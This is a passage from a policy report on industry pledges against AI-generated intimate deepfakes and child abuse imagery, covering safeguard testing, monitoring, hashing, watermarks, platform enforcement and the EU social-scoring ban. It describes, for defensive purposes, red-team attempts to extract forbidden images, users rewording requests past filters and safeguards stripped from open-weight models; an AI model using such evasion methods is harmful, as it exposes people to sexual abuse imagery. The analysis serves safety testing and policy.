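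Even a 0.1 per cent failure rate would mean a thousand images from a million attempts. The calculation also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, but determined users will try things that no tester thought of. The result should be treated as a minimum standard, and a product such as Grok's photo feature would have failed it within minutes.

### Testing for child abuse images

Testers can't measure failures in this way for CSAM, because making even one image is a crime in most countries. Just sending the request to a working generator could count as an attempted offence. The UK government wrote in a policy paper that, as a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

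Some indirect tests avoid generating abuse images. A company can disconnect the generator and run written requests through the request filter alone. It can also test separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic children in ordinary scenes. If the model does both, the company should assume that it can combine them. An organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images can run the company's output classifier on them and send back only the scores. Each of these tests checks only one part of the system, so together they can still miss failures that appear only when all the parts work together.

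Britain has begun to change its law to allow direct tests. The original bill would have let ministers authorise tests only for investigating tools that generate child abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed a broader power that would also cover extreme pornography and NCII, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, presented it to the House of Lords later that month as a defence for "authorised persons" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Technology companies and child-safety charities could apply to test models before release (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*).

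The power is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which came into force on 29 June 2026. It covers the offences of making, requesting or sharing fake intimate images of adults, as well as CSAM offences. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, withdraw it, and make it a crime to break the conditions.

These sections let the minister create defences through regulations, but only for people the minister has authorised. A company that wants to test in Britain therefore needs both regulations in force and its own authorisation before it begins. The government also planned a group of experts to keep the testing secure, prevent leaks of illegal images and look after the researchers, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). Looking at such images can cause lasting distress, so an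 authorised company should automate as much of the testing as it can.

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a proposal by Stanford researchers for a US safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from prosecution for responsible testing. Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the researchers, repeated the call after the Grok episode in an opinion piece that Newser summarises. She compared AI developers with software security researchers, whom the Justice Department protected for good-faith work only in 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks American states for a similar safe harbour and for clearer rules on attempted offences.

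Under a safe harbour, an offender might pose as a tester, and a company might store or leak the material its tests produce. The British approach of naming testers in advance reduces those risks, but it is slower and may exclude small developers. A voluntary commitment can't override the law, so it should require the indirect tests and make direct ones conditional on clear legal permission where the company works.

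### Wording for a testable promise

The wording below turns the three promises of 2024 into tasks whose results a company can publish. "Covered product" means any image or video product within the pledge's scope clause. The numbers are a starting point for negotiation. A small developer could share a set of test requests with others to reduce costs. An outside body should keep some of the requests secret so that nobody can train a model just to pass.

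> Before we release a covered product, and again after any change to its model or safeguards, we will:
>
> 1. check all images and video used to train or fine-tune its model against recognised lists of known child abuse images and, where we have access, of intimate images reported by victims; remove every match; and report matches as the law requires;
> 2. remove nude and sexual images from that data, or publish our reason for keeping them and remove all images of children instead;
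> 3. make at least 3,000 varied attempts to obtain sexual images of adults, using only invented people or adults who have consented, and repeat them on the model without the product's other safeguards;
> 4. test the product's safeguards against child abuse images without making any such image, unless the law expressly permits it;
> 5. release the product, or keep it available after a change, only if the attempts on the complete product show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds;
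> 6. publish the number of attempts, the number that succeeded with and without the other safeguards, and the share of lawful test requests that the product refused.
>
> For models already on the market, we will complete these steps within six months of signing. If we can no longer check the original training data, we will say so publicly and complete the remaining steps.

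## Monitoring use after release

After release, users try things that no tester thought of, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for this. It can't do so for an open-weight model on somebody's home computer, which means monitoring is limited to hosted services such as chatbots and online photo editors.

### One request through a hosted service

If a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to an online editor and asks it to remove her jacket, the company can first check his account, including his payment details and any earlier bans. These checks make it harder for banned users to return, but they don't reveal what he intends. Nolan (2026) reported that lawmakers and victims called Grok's restriction to paying customers "insulting" and "not effective".

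OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one way to screen requests. A language model refuses those that break OpenAI's policies. A separate "safety reasoning model" then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, because a harmless sentence can become a harmful instruction when it refers to a particular photograph.

Software can detect nudity, words for undressing and, less reliably, a child's face, but it can't detect whether the person pictured consented. The photograph is the same whether a colleague agreed to the edit or knows nothing about it. The company could require a live selfie that matches the face in the photograph, but it would then collect biometric data from everyone who edits a portrait. A general photo editor can avoid the problem by refusing to make realistic nudes of any real person, though this would also block some edits that the person pictured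 has agreed to.

If the request passes, the image model may still decline or draw something harmless, depending on its training. Another check examines the finished picture before the man sees it. It can catch requests whose disguised wording got past earlier checks, but it can't tell a real woman from an invented one unless it also has the uploaded photograph. Video needs more checks. OpenAI's *Sora 2* lists output frames and audio transcripts among what its classifiers examine.

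Removing a jacket is harmless, so all these checks would probably allow it. The man might then ask for thinner fabric, and then for a swimsuit. Each request could pass as fashion retouching, and the progression is visible only in a log that connects them. A human reviewer who reads the log might also notice that he has uploaded photographs of six colleagues. The reviewer still couldn't tell whether they had consented, but would have much better grounds for suspicion.

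The company then decides what to do about the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, restrictions and termination, and says the choice depends partly on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

If the picture shows a child, American law requires the company to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. That duty doesn't cover intimate images of adults, so probably nobody tells the colleague. The company has a picture of her but doesn't know her name, and using her face to search for her would itself invade her privacy.

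The victim therefore has to find the picture herself and complain. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) offers a form that people can use without an account, and promises removal within 48 hours and notice of the outcome. But companies do not always respond to reports. In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl used OpenAI's form for European users to report content about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of their 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

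A company also has to monitor every route to the model. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that Grok's own website and app still produced full nudity after X had added its safeguards.

### Why most alarms are false

Abusive requests are rare compared with ordinary ones, so even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, are abusive. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. That makes 9,500 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, so under 9 per cent of the flags are right. In general:

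share of flags that are right = *p* × *c* ÷ [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Here *p* is the share of requests that are abusive, *c* is the share of those the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *p* is this small, *f* matters most. Catching every abusive request would barely change the result, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about half the flags correct.

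Suppose the service runs a second, independent check on every flagged request, and this check keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 2 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 8,550 correct flags and 1,998 false ones, so about 81 per cent are correct. But the service now misses 1,450 abusive requests a day instead of 500. If it instead ran both checks on every request and blocked whatever either one flagged, it would catch more abuse but also block more legitimate requests.

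| The service blocks a request if | Abusive, blocked | Abusive, missed | Innocent, blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first check flags it | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| both checks flag it | 8,550 | 1,450 | 1,998 | 81% |
| either check flags it | 9,950 | 50 | about 297,700 | 3% |

OpenAI's image system blocks a picture if any one layer flags it, which is reasonable because an innocent user loses only one picture. Losing an account is much worse, so a company should ban people only when several signals indicate misuse and a person has reviewed the case. The second check also makes human review more practical. At 30 seconds each, the first classifier's 109,400 flags would occupy 114 reviewers for eight hours a day, but the 10,548 that remain after the second check would need only 11.

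Real checks are not independent, so they work less well together than the table suggests. OpenAI uses the same safety reasoning model on uploads and on finished pictures, and a weakness in that model could affect both checks. Even separate classifiers often learn from similar data and wrongly flag the same beach photographs. If the second check kept 30 per cent of the false flags instead of 2 per cent, fewer than a quarter of the remaining flags would be right. Determined users also reword a request until it passes every check, then tell others what worked. A company can measure how dependent the checks are by running both on the same requests and counting how often they fail together.

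### Fingerprints of known images

Companies can check pictures that users upload with the same kind of hashes, or fingerprints, that they can use to screen training data, and the software doesn't have to judge what a picture shows. StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs and MD5 for videos, according to its *FAQ*. PDQ and PhotoDNA tolerate small changes to a picture, but MD5 matches only identical files, so re-saving a video in another format prevents a match.

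The victim's device computes a hash of the picture, and the picture never leaves the device. StopNCII sends the hash to participating companies, which compare it with new uploads and review any match under their own rules. The service is being used to protect two million images, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Google has also agreed to use the hashes, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*.

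StopNCII may fail to match a picture that has been cropped or filtered, and it doesn't cover encrypted messages or companies that haven't joined. The person in the picture must have a copy and submit it herself. StopNCII accepts deepfakes, but a victim can hash one only after she has found it, and by then other people may have seen it.

A hash list can only slow the spread of a deepfake after somebody has added its hash. It can't stop someone from making a new one, because the colleague's holiday photograph isn't intimate and so isn't on any list, and the fake doesn't exist until the model produces it.

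Hashes are more useful against people who use AI to alter existing abuse images of children. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 145,000 reports of this in 2025, compared with more than 30,000 reports of users who tried to create CSAM by uploading pictures and writing prompts. Part of the difference may arise because companies find known images far more easily than new ones. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC analysts review each picture at least three times before adding its hash to the list.

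### Watermarks and provenance data

Provenance data is a signed record in a file that states what made the picture and when. It disappears if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is an invisible pattern in the picture itself, which a matching detector can find. It usually survives a screenshot, but heavy editing can damage it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses the C2PA standard for provenance data and Google DeepMind's SynthID for the watermark.

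The White House promise of July 2023 accepted either method for systems within its scope, and the mark didn't have to identify the user.

European Union law now requires AI systems to mark their output, whatever the size of the model. Systems new to the market since 2 August 2026 have had to do so from the start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave older systems until 2 December.

A voluntary code explains how companies can comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that most signatories will need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce. The marks must withstand cropping, recompression and deliberate attempts at removal. Signatories must offer a detector, generally for free, that does not keep copies of the pictures people submit.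 By 2 February 2027, they must also make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA meets the code's criteria for metadata.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section of the code, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, according to the European Commission (2026). xAI was not on the list, though the legal duty still applies to it. The regulation of July 2026 states that such codes don't grant a presumption of compliance, although WSGR Data Advisor writes that following this one does.

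If a fake nude carries a mark, the victim could use a detector to find out which company's system made it, and the company's records could then identify the account used. Companies could pledge to search their records when a victim asks, preserve what they find, and disclose the user's identity only through a lawful process. If the detector finds no mark, the victim learns little, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the marking off.

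### What companies disclose

OpenAI's system card gives the most detailed test results. When OpenAI tried to obtain forbidden sexual images from the stronger of its two new image models, the safeguards blocked 89.1 per cent of the attempts, the model produced a safe picture in 10.4 per cent, and it produced a forbidden one in 0.52 per cent. OpenAI depends much more on blocking for sexual content than for forbidden content as a whole, for which the model produced a safe picture in 77 per cent of attempts.

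The percentages are consistent with one success in 193 prompts. If so, OpenAI can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 2.4 per cent of such attempts succeed. OpenAI also places "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a separate mixed category, where 1.64 per cent succeeded, so neither figure measures NCII by itself. The card includes no false-alarm rate for the image safeguards.

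Apart from test results, the main figures that companies publish on sexual content concern children. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, 69 per cent more. More abuse, more users or better detection could each explain the rise. The totals also don't show the number of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or picture.

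Anthropic also publishes figures on mistakes. The table combines Anthropic (2025) for the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) for the first half of 2026.

| | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
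| Successful share of appeals | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| Sent to NCMEC | 613 items | 5,005 items | 15,079 reports |

The bans cover every kind of violation, including using the service from an unsupported country, so they are a poor measure of sexual misuse. The figures for child abuse are more specific. Of the 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 84 per cent came from hash matches and 13 per cent from a classifier that looks for new material. A year earlier, Anthropic mentioned only hash matching, so some of the increase in reports probably comes from using more detection methods.

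Anthropic also publishes threat reports, including one about an espionage campaign that used AI. These reports describe how particular offenders worked, which helps other companies recognise the same methods, but they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

Large report totals can be misleading. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon and concerned possible CSAM in training data, and they contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. Another 133,000 reports were too vague for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI. NCMEC also named companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to locate the offence, including Amazon's AI services, Character Technologies, Invoke and xAI. It saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

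### Privacy and wrongly blocked users

Monitoring requires a company to store people's photographs and requests, at least for a while. Thieves could steal these records, employees could misuse them, and governments can ask for them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data such as account details, and 28 emergency requests.

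The person in the picture has a claim to privacy too, and often never agreed to the upload. Deleting everything immediately would protect her from a leak but also destroy evidence she might need. A sensible compromise is to delete unflagged pictures within days but keep their hashes for longer. A hash can confirm that a particular picture passed through the service, but nobody can rebuild the picture from it. Flagged cases would be stored separately, with access limited to a few trained reviewers.

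Innocent people will also lose access to their accounts. Judging an account on its history, not on a single flag, reduces these mistakes. If 1 per cent of innocent requests trigger a false flag, someone who makes 20 requests has an 18 per cent chance of at least one flag, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of three or more. These figures assume that false flags are independent, but they tend to affect the same people repeatedly. A lingerie shop or a breast surgeon could receive three in one morning. The company should therefore have a person look at the pictures before it bans anyone, and it should let legitimate businesses explain their work in advance.

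Appeals provide some evidence of how often bans are wrong. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.4 per cent. The error rate could be higher, because most banned users never appealed. It would be about 11 per cent if those who appealed were typical, but people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Maynard's *DSA appeals* reports that users of very large online platforms in the EU won 39.1 per cent of decided complaints in the second half of 2025. Those complaints mostly concern other kinds of decisions, so the comparison shows only that appeals can reveal many mistakes.

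### Figures that a pledge should require

If the pledge didn't specify a measure, a company could choose a flattering one. TikTok (2025) reports an accuracy rate of 99.2 per cent for its moderation, which shows that a large platform is willing to publish such a figure. But accuracy can be a poor measure when abuse is rare. In the example of 10 million requests, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, while the one that catches 95 per cent of the abuse would be right only 99.0 per cent of the time.

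The following figures are harder to manipulate. A company should publish them every six months for each image or video product:

- the number of requests, and how many each check blocked as sexual;
- the share of those blocks that human reviewers judged wrong, based on a random sample;
- an estimate of how many sexual images of real people got past every check;
- bans for sexual misuse alone, with the numbers of appeals and reversals;
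- victims' reports, with the share that led to removal and the typical time taken;
- reports to authorities, divided into known and new images, with the share that contained enough information to act on;
- the share of test pictures whose watermark survived a screenshot, cropping and compression.

Companies should already be able to do much of this. OpenAI, for example, has to publish regular reports on its moderation in the EU under the Digital Services Act, and could use the same categories to report on its moderation worldwide.

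The number of missed images is the hardest figure to estimate. If a service misses 1,450 abusive requests among 10 million, a reviewer would have to look at about 6,900 unblocked requests, on average, to find one. A company can save effort by sampling more heavily from requests that its classifiers nearly blocked, then adjusting the total for the uneven sampling. It still needs some purely random checks to find abuse that gets low scores because the classifiers don't recognise it. Reviewers should see blurred or cropped versions where possible, since most of the pictures in a random sample will belong to people who did nothing wrong.

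## Reaching open models, app makers and hosting sites

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can't monitor its use or take the file back. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which signal that someone has removed their safeguards.

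Resale weakens control in another way. A company that rents out a model still receives every request, but the requests come from its customer's servers, so the company may not know who is using the customer's app. If the customer resells access to other businesses, the company may not even know that an app exists.

A developer therefore can't credibly promise that nobody will use its open model for NCII, but it can promise what it will do before release. The companies that later handle the model can promise to refuse service to people who misuse it.

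### Developers of open weights

Testing before release matters most for open models, because the developer can't fix a downloaded copy. The tests have to cover the model alone, since people who download it don't have to use the developer's filters. If a pledge lets a company release any product whose complete version passes, it should state that the complete version of an open-weight product is the model without filters. The developer should also repeat the tests after some ordinary fine-tuning, which can bring suppressed concepts back.

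A staged release provides evidence that tests can't. The developer first offers the model on its own servers and sees what people ask for and how often the model complies before deciding whether to publish the weights. This helps only if the developer has said in advance what failure rate would stop the release. Giving the weights to selected researchers first is riskier. Meta did this with the first version of its language model Llama in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later.

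A licence can forbid sexual images of people who haven't consented and require anyone who shares a variant of the model to keep that restriction. The licence for the first Stable Diffusion models forbade using them to harass people and had to accompany every variant, yet hobbyists later published thousands of variants made to depict real women. A licence has little effect on an anonymous hobbyist whom nobody is likely to sue, but more on a company that sells an app under its own name.

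A licence also gives a hosting site a reason to remove a model. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder of the site took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing, partly because it broke the terms of the software it was built on. Similar models of President Biden stayed up. Licence terms apply consistently only if people enforce them consistently, so a developer should promise to look for breaches itself and report them to hosts within a fixed time.

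### Companies that rent out models

In December 2023 OctoML ended its contract to supply the computing for image generation on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, over sexual images. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that leaked chats showed OctoML's executives discussing images that "could be categorized as child pornography". After the leak became public, and before ending the contract, OctoML added a filter that blocked even a plain request for a nude woman.

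Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and within days announced that it had found a possible replacement. The publicity led Civitai to start blocking sexual requests that named celebrities, but 404 Media found that the block worked for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus and not for some others.

The case suggests that several suppliers should make the same pledge, so that a customer who loses one can't simply hire another. It also suggests that the pledge should set a deadline for acting, counted from the day staff learn of the abuse, because OctoML acted only after outsiders found out.

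Before giving a customer access to an image model, a supplier could ask for the legal name of the business, its owners, and every app or website that will use the model. The contract could ban sexual edits of real people, make resellers carry out the same checks, and let the supplier test the finished app without notice. Checks at signing aren't enough, because the network of disguised apps that WIRED uncovered showed some visitors a harmless product and others a nudifier. A supplier can detect this more easily than an app store because it can see the traffic. For example, it could easily notice a language-tutoring app that sends thousands of photographs of women for editing.

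### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai signed the Safety by Design principles on child safety in 2024, but it adopted its strictest rule on adults later, under commercial pressure. Its first step, in August 2024, was to ban "bounties" for depictions of real people. Bounties are small payments that users offer for a model or picture they want.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, though a model made from innocent pictures can also produce sexual ones. Such requests continued after the ban, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their results. Civitai's standard notice that only non-sexual images of real people were allowed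 appeared on 14 of the 24 sexual requests, compared with 86 per cent of the others. The researchers could see only bounties that were still public, so they couldn't tell how many Civitai had removed.

In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor. It had already stopped people earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. Now it banned all such models and pictures, including innocent ones. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also cited new US and European laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports, but the one-week deadline came from the payment firms.

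The site deleted at least 50,000 models after giving uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users organised to save as many models as they could, and by July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The copies had names such as "Test model", and a separate website identified each one. Other users moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art, which then restricted sexual and celebrity models too. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes that decision to the same kind of pressure.

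The removal was partly successful. The copies on Hugging Face amount to about a tenth of the deleted models, although more may exist elsewhere, and a casual visitor could no longer find them by searching for a woman's name. The ban did not affect files that people had already downloaded. Its effect on the number of fake nudes is unknown, because nobody can count what people make at home.

Payment firms had also made promises. In September 2024 the White House announced that Cash App and Square were curbing payment services for companies that produce, solicit or publish image-based sexual abuse, and would share warning signs with other firms. The announcement included no figures for judging the result. Sherman reports that a year later, 47 state and territory attorneys general were still writing to technology and financial companies to demand action.

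A pledge for payment firms should name NCII and the tools sold for making it, rather than ban adult business in general, and should not restrict consensual adult content. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that the payment company Stripe refused customers in the adult industry while processing payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography. Pressure from payment firms also led Civitai to ban several lawful fetishes, and Tensor.Art restricted pornography of every kind.

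### Hugging Face

Hugging Face bans sexual content made "without explicit consent", but in July 2025 it had no explicit rule against models of real people. That month, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent the company links to models that clearly broke the existing rule, including one of an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the most active uploaders. When asked about the problem, it invited people to report such content.

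A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the model of the actress was gone, along with some or all of the other uploads from the accounts the publication had originally identified. Most of those accounts still existed, however, and the site hosted many similar tools, including more than a dozen from one user for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. Removing many of the files that journalists reported had not stopped others from appearing.

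Hugging Face could have found many of the Civitai files without waiting for reports. Civitai gives each model a hash, and Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the deleted models' hashes. A journalist at 404 Media used the list to trace the renamed copies. A host can make the same comparison automatically whenever someone uploads a file. This check would miss any file altered even slightly, but it would stop people from copying one site's deleted collection unaltered to another.

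The site also runs tools itself, on web pages called "Spaces" where visitors can use a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the AI Forensics audit that included the decoy pages, used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces. Only 3 per cent of them checked the pictures they produced, and none checked requests or uploaded photographs. Reading the code could miss safeguards inside the models, so the researchers also tested nine image editors on a picture of a woman who doesn't exist. Seven undressed her on request, with no attempt to bypass safeguards. The sample was small, but these were the editors that the site ranked highest.

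In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan noted that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said it couldn't technically filter requests or outputs across the whole platform. Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could easily do so. Filtering may be possible but harder than Bouchaud suggests, because Spaces contain their creators' own code and don't all handle pictures in the same way. Rather than build one filter for 1.5 million Spaces, Hugging Face could refuse to list a public image editor until its creator adds a working filter, and test the most popular editors itself. Some creators already use a free checker that came with Stable Diffusion.

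Some pages promoting nudifiers disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though WIRED couldn't establish why. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could matter more for a pledge, because Nvidia signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Joint Commitment of 2026. A scope clause that included businesses under common control would extend Nvidia's promises to the site.

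### GitHub and the open-source objection

Open-source developers object that they can't control how others use their work, and that hosts will drive out useful software if they punish developers for misuse. They made this case at length in 2024, when GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, proposed a rule on deepfake tools. The rule prohibits projects that are made for creating NCII, or that encourage or hint at such use. GitHub took public comments for 30 days and brought the rule into force in May.

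GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* contains comments on the proposed rule. One developer asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion, and said it would hardly prevent deepfakes if it didn't. Others called the wording vague or compared the tools to kitchen knives. The developer of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, warned that researchers would go underground and that deepfake detectors would then have no training data.

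GitHub's staff replied that general-purpose tools and research shared in good faith could stay. They compared the rule with GitHub's policy on malicious software, which permits security research but not projects that people are using in live attacks. GitHub now judges each project in context, looking at how its author has configured, marketed and documented it, which sites it links to and what help the author gives. The current rule also covers tools for making CSAM and terrorist propaganda.

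GitHub, for example, told DeepFaceLab's author to remove links to MrDeepFakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes, but wanted the program itself to stay public. The rule changed how the project presented itself without limiting what its code could do. The author complained that the links led only to discussions, and said that future work would go to paying customers instead.

That limit is real, but the rule can still apply to developers because they choose the name, sample pictures and instructions, even though they can't know what every user will do. The political tools that Transformer found had file names showing that their makers meant them for use with a pornographic image model. When one host has already examined and removed a variant, other hosts can start from that decision.

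Judging by purpose becomes harder once uploaders learn to hide it. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED that sample pictures on Hugging Face now tend to hint at sexual use without showing it. Judging by purpose also misses general tools, and the editors that undressed the invented woman were mostly presented as ordinary photo software. A pledge should therefore require hosts to judge downloadable files by purpose, because hosts can't see how people use them. It should also require hosts to test what the tools running on their own servers do, whatever their developers intended.

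### App stores, advertising and search

Apple and Google have not enforced their rules as strictly as they are written. They removed dozens of nudify apps in January 2026, but new ones soon appeared in their stores. In October Apple explicitly banned nudify apps, including those disguised as ordinary photo editors, though Sherman points out that its existing rules already prohibited them. About two weeks later, WIRED published its findings on the network of disguised apps. Apple had not yet found these apps, but many may have entered the store before the change, so the report doesn't prove that the new wording failed.

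Besides adding another rule, an app store could promise to retest image apps at random after approval, using ordinary phones and following the apps' own advertisements. Because it holds developers' account and payment details, it could also publish how many removed apps came from developers it had removed before. If most did, better identity checks would help, but if most came from new developers, the store would have to concentrate on testing.

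Meta's ban on promoting nudifiers has a similar record. The White House listed the ban among the industry's measures in September 2024, yet Meta's platforms ran thousands of adverts for nudifiers the following year. Advertising companies should promise to verify who is paying and to visit the advertised page from an ordinary phone, both before and after the advert starts running.

The search measures of September 2024 dealt with existing images. Microsoft's pilot with StopNCII aimed to remove copies of reported images from Bing's results, and Google had updated its search engine that July to make intimate images harder to find. But removing a search result leaves the image on the original website and doesn't stop other sites from making new ones. A search engine could separately promise to stop listing sites whose main purpose is digitally undressing people in photos.

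Such websites rely on other companies' services. Researchers examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites with AI-generated NCII, 38 of which contained little else, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). The most common provider was Cloudflare for hosting, Google for security certificates and advertising, and Proton for email. These services are largely automatic, so the companies may not have known about the sites, but they could promise to act when someone reports one.

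Losing a supplier can shut a site down. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, announcing that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that the site had lost data. Civitai found a possible replacement for its supplier OctoML within days. A site that can replace its supplier quickly will survive unless the other suppliers refuse it too, and this is the best argument for a joint promise by suppliers.

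### Who can promise what

| Actor | Credible promise | Beyond its control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of open weights | Test the bare model; run it on its own servers first; publish the failure rate that would stop release; report licence breaches to hosts | What people do with downloaded copies |
| Company renting out a model | Identify customers and their apps; apply the same terms to resellers; test apps without notice; cut off abusers by a deadline | Whether a customer finds another supplier |
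| Model host, for downloads | Remove variants meant for sexual images of real people; block identical re-uploads; ban repeat offenders; share hashes with other hosts | Copies that people already have |
| Model host, for tools it runs | List image editors only with a working filter; test the most popular ones | Use of the same models elsewhere |
| Code host | Remove projects designed or marketed for NCII; hear appeals; publish the number removed | Misuse of general-purpose code |
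| App store | Retest apps after approval; keep out developers it has banned; publish how many return | Websites, and apps from other sources |
| Advertising company | Verify advertisers; check the page that an ordinary user reaches | Visitors who come by other routes |
| Search engine | Remove reported pictures and their copies from results; stop listing nudify sites | The pictures and sites themselves |
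| Payment firm | Refuse businesses that sell NCII or tools made for it, while serving lawful adult businesses | Free tools and other ways to pay |
| Web host, email or certificate provider | Investigate reported sites by a deadline; drop those dedicated to NCII | Whether a site finds a replacement |

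## Writing a promise on social scoring

A company has to define the misuse of social scores closely before it can promise to prevent it, because a score is only a number or a label, and whether it does harm depends on who uses it and for what. It is easier to check whether an image generator is undressing people, since the company can look at the pictures. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed definition of prohibited social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c), which has applied since February 2025.

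### The European definition

The article bans supplying or using an AI system for certain kinds of rating. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission reads each part. Its reading isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A practice is banned only if it meets all of the following conditions.

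To count as social scoring, a system has to evaluate or classify people. The result can be a number, a ranking or a label. Scores for organisations generally don't count, but a school's score could if it adds up ratings of its pupils' behaviour and directly affects those pupils.

The ban applies only if the data cover "a certain period of time", so a one-off grade for behaviour in one specific setting normally falls outside it. A landlord who runs the software once on two years of posts would probably still meet this condition, because the Commission wants regulators to consider all the circumstances to make the ban harder to evade.

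The rating has to be based on social behaviour or personal traits, and both terms are broad. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Traits include income, address, health and the type of car someone drives. Traits count whether the person supplied them or the system inferred or predicted them.

The score has to lead to worse treatment, or be capable of doing so. An extra inspection counts as worse treatment, even if the person loses nothing by it. Scoring still counts when a human makes the final decision, as long as the AI's output plays a sufficiently important part. Rewards can also count, because favouring some people means treating others less well.

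Finally, that treatment must be unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or applied in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission gives the example of a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

This condition separates social scoring from ordinary business. An insurer might raise the premium of a driver whose car's sensors record speeding, and an online shop might offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods. Both businesses rate behaviour over time and treat people differently as a result. The Commission considers both practices lawful if the treatment is proportionate, because the data relate directly to the decision.

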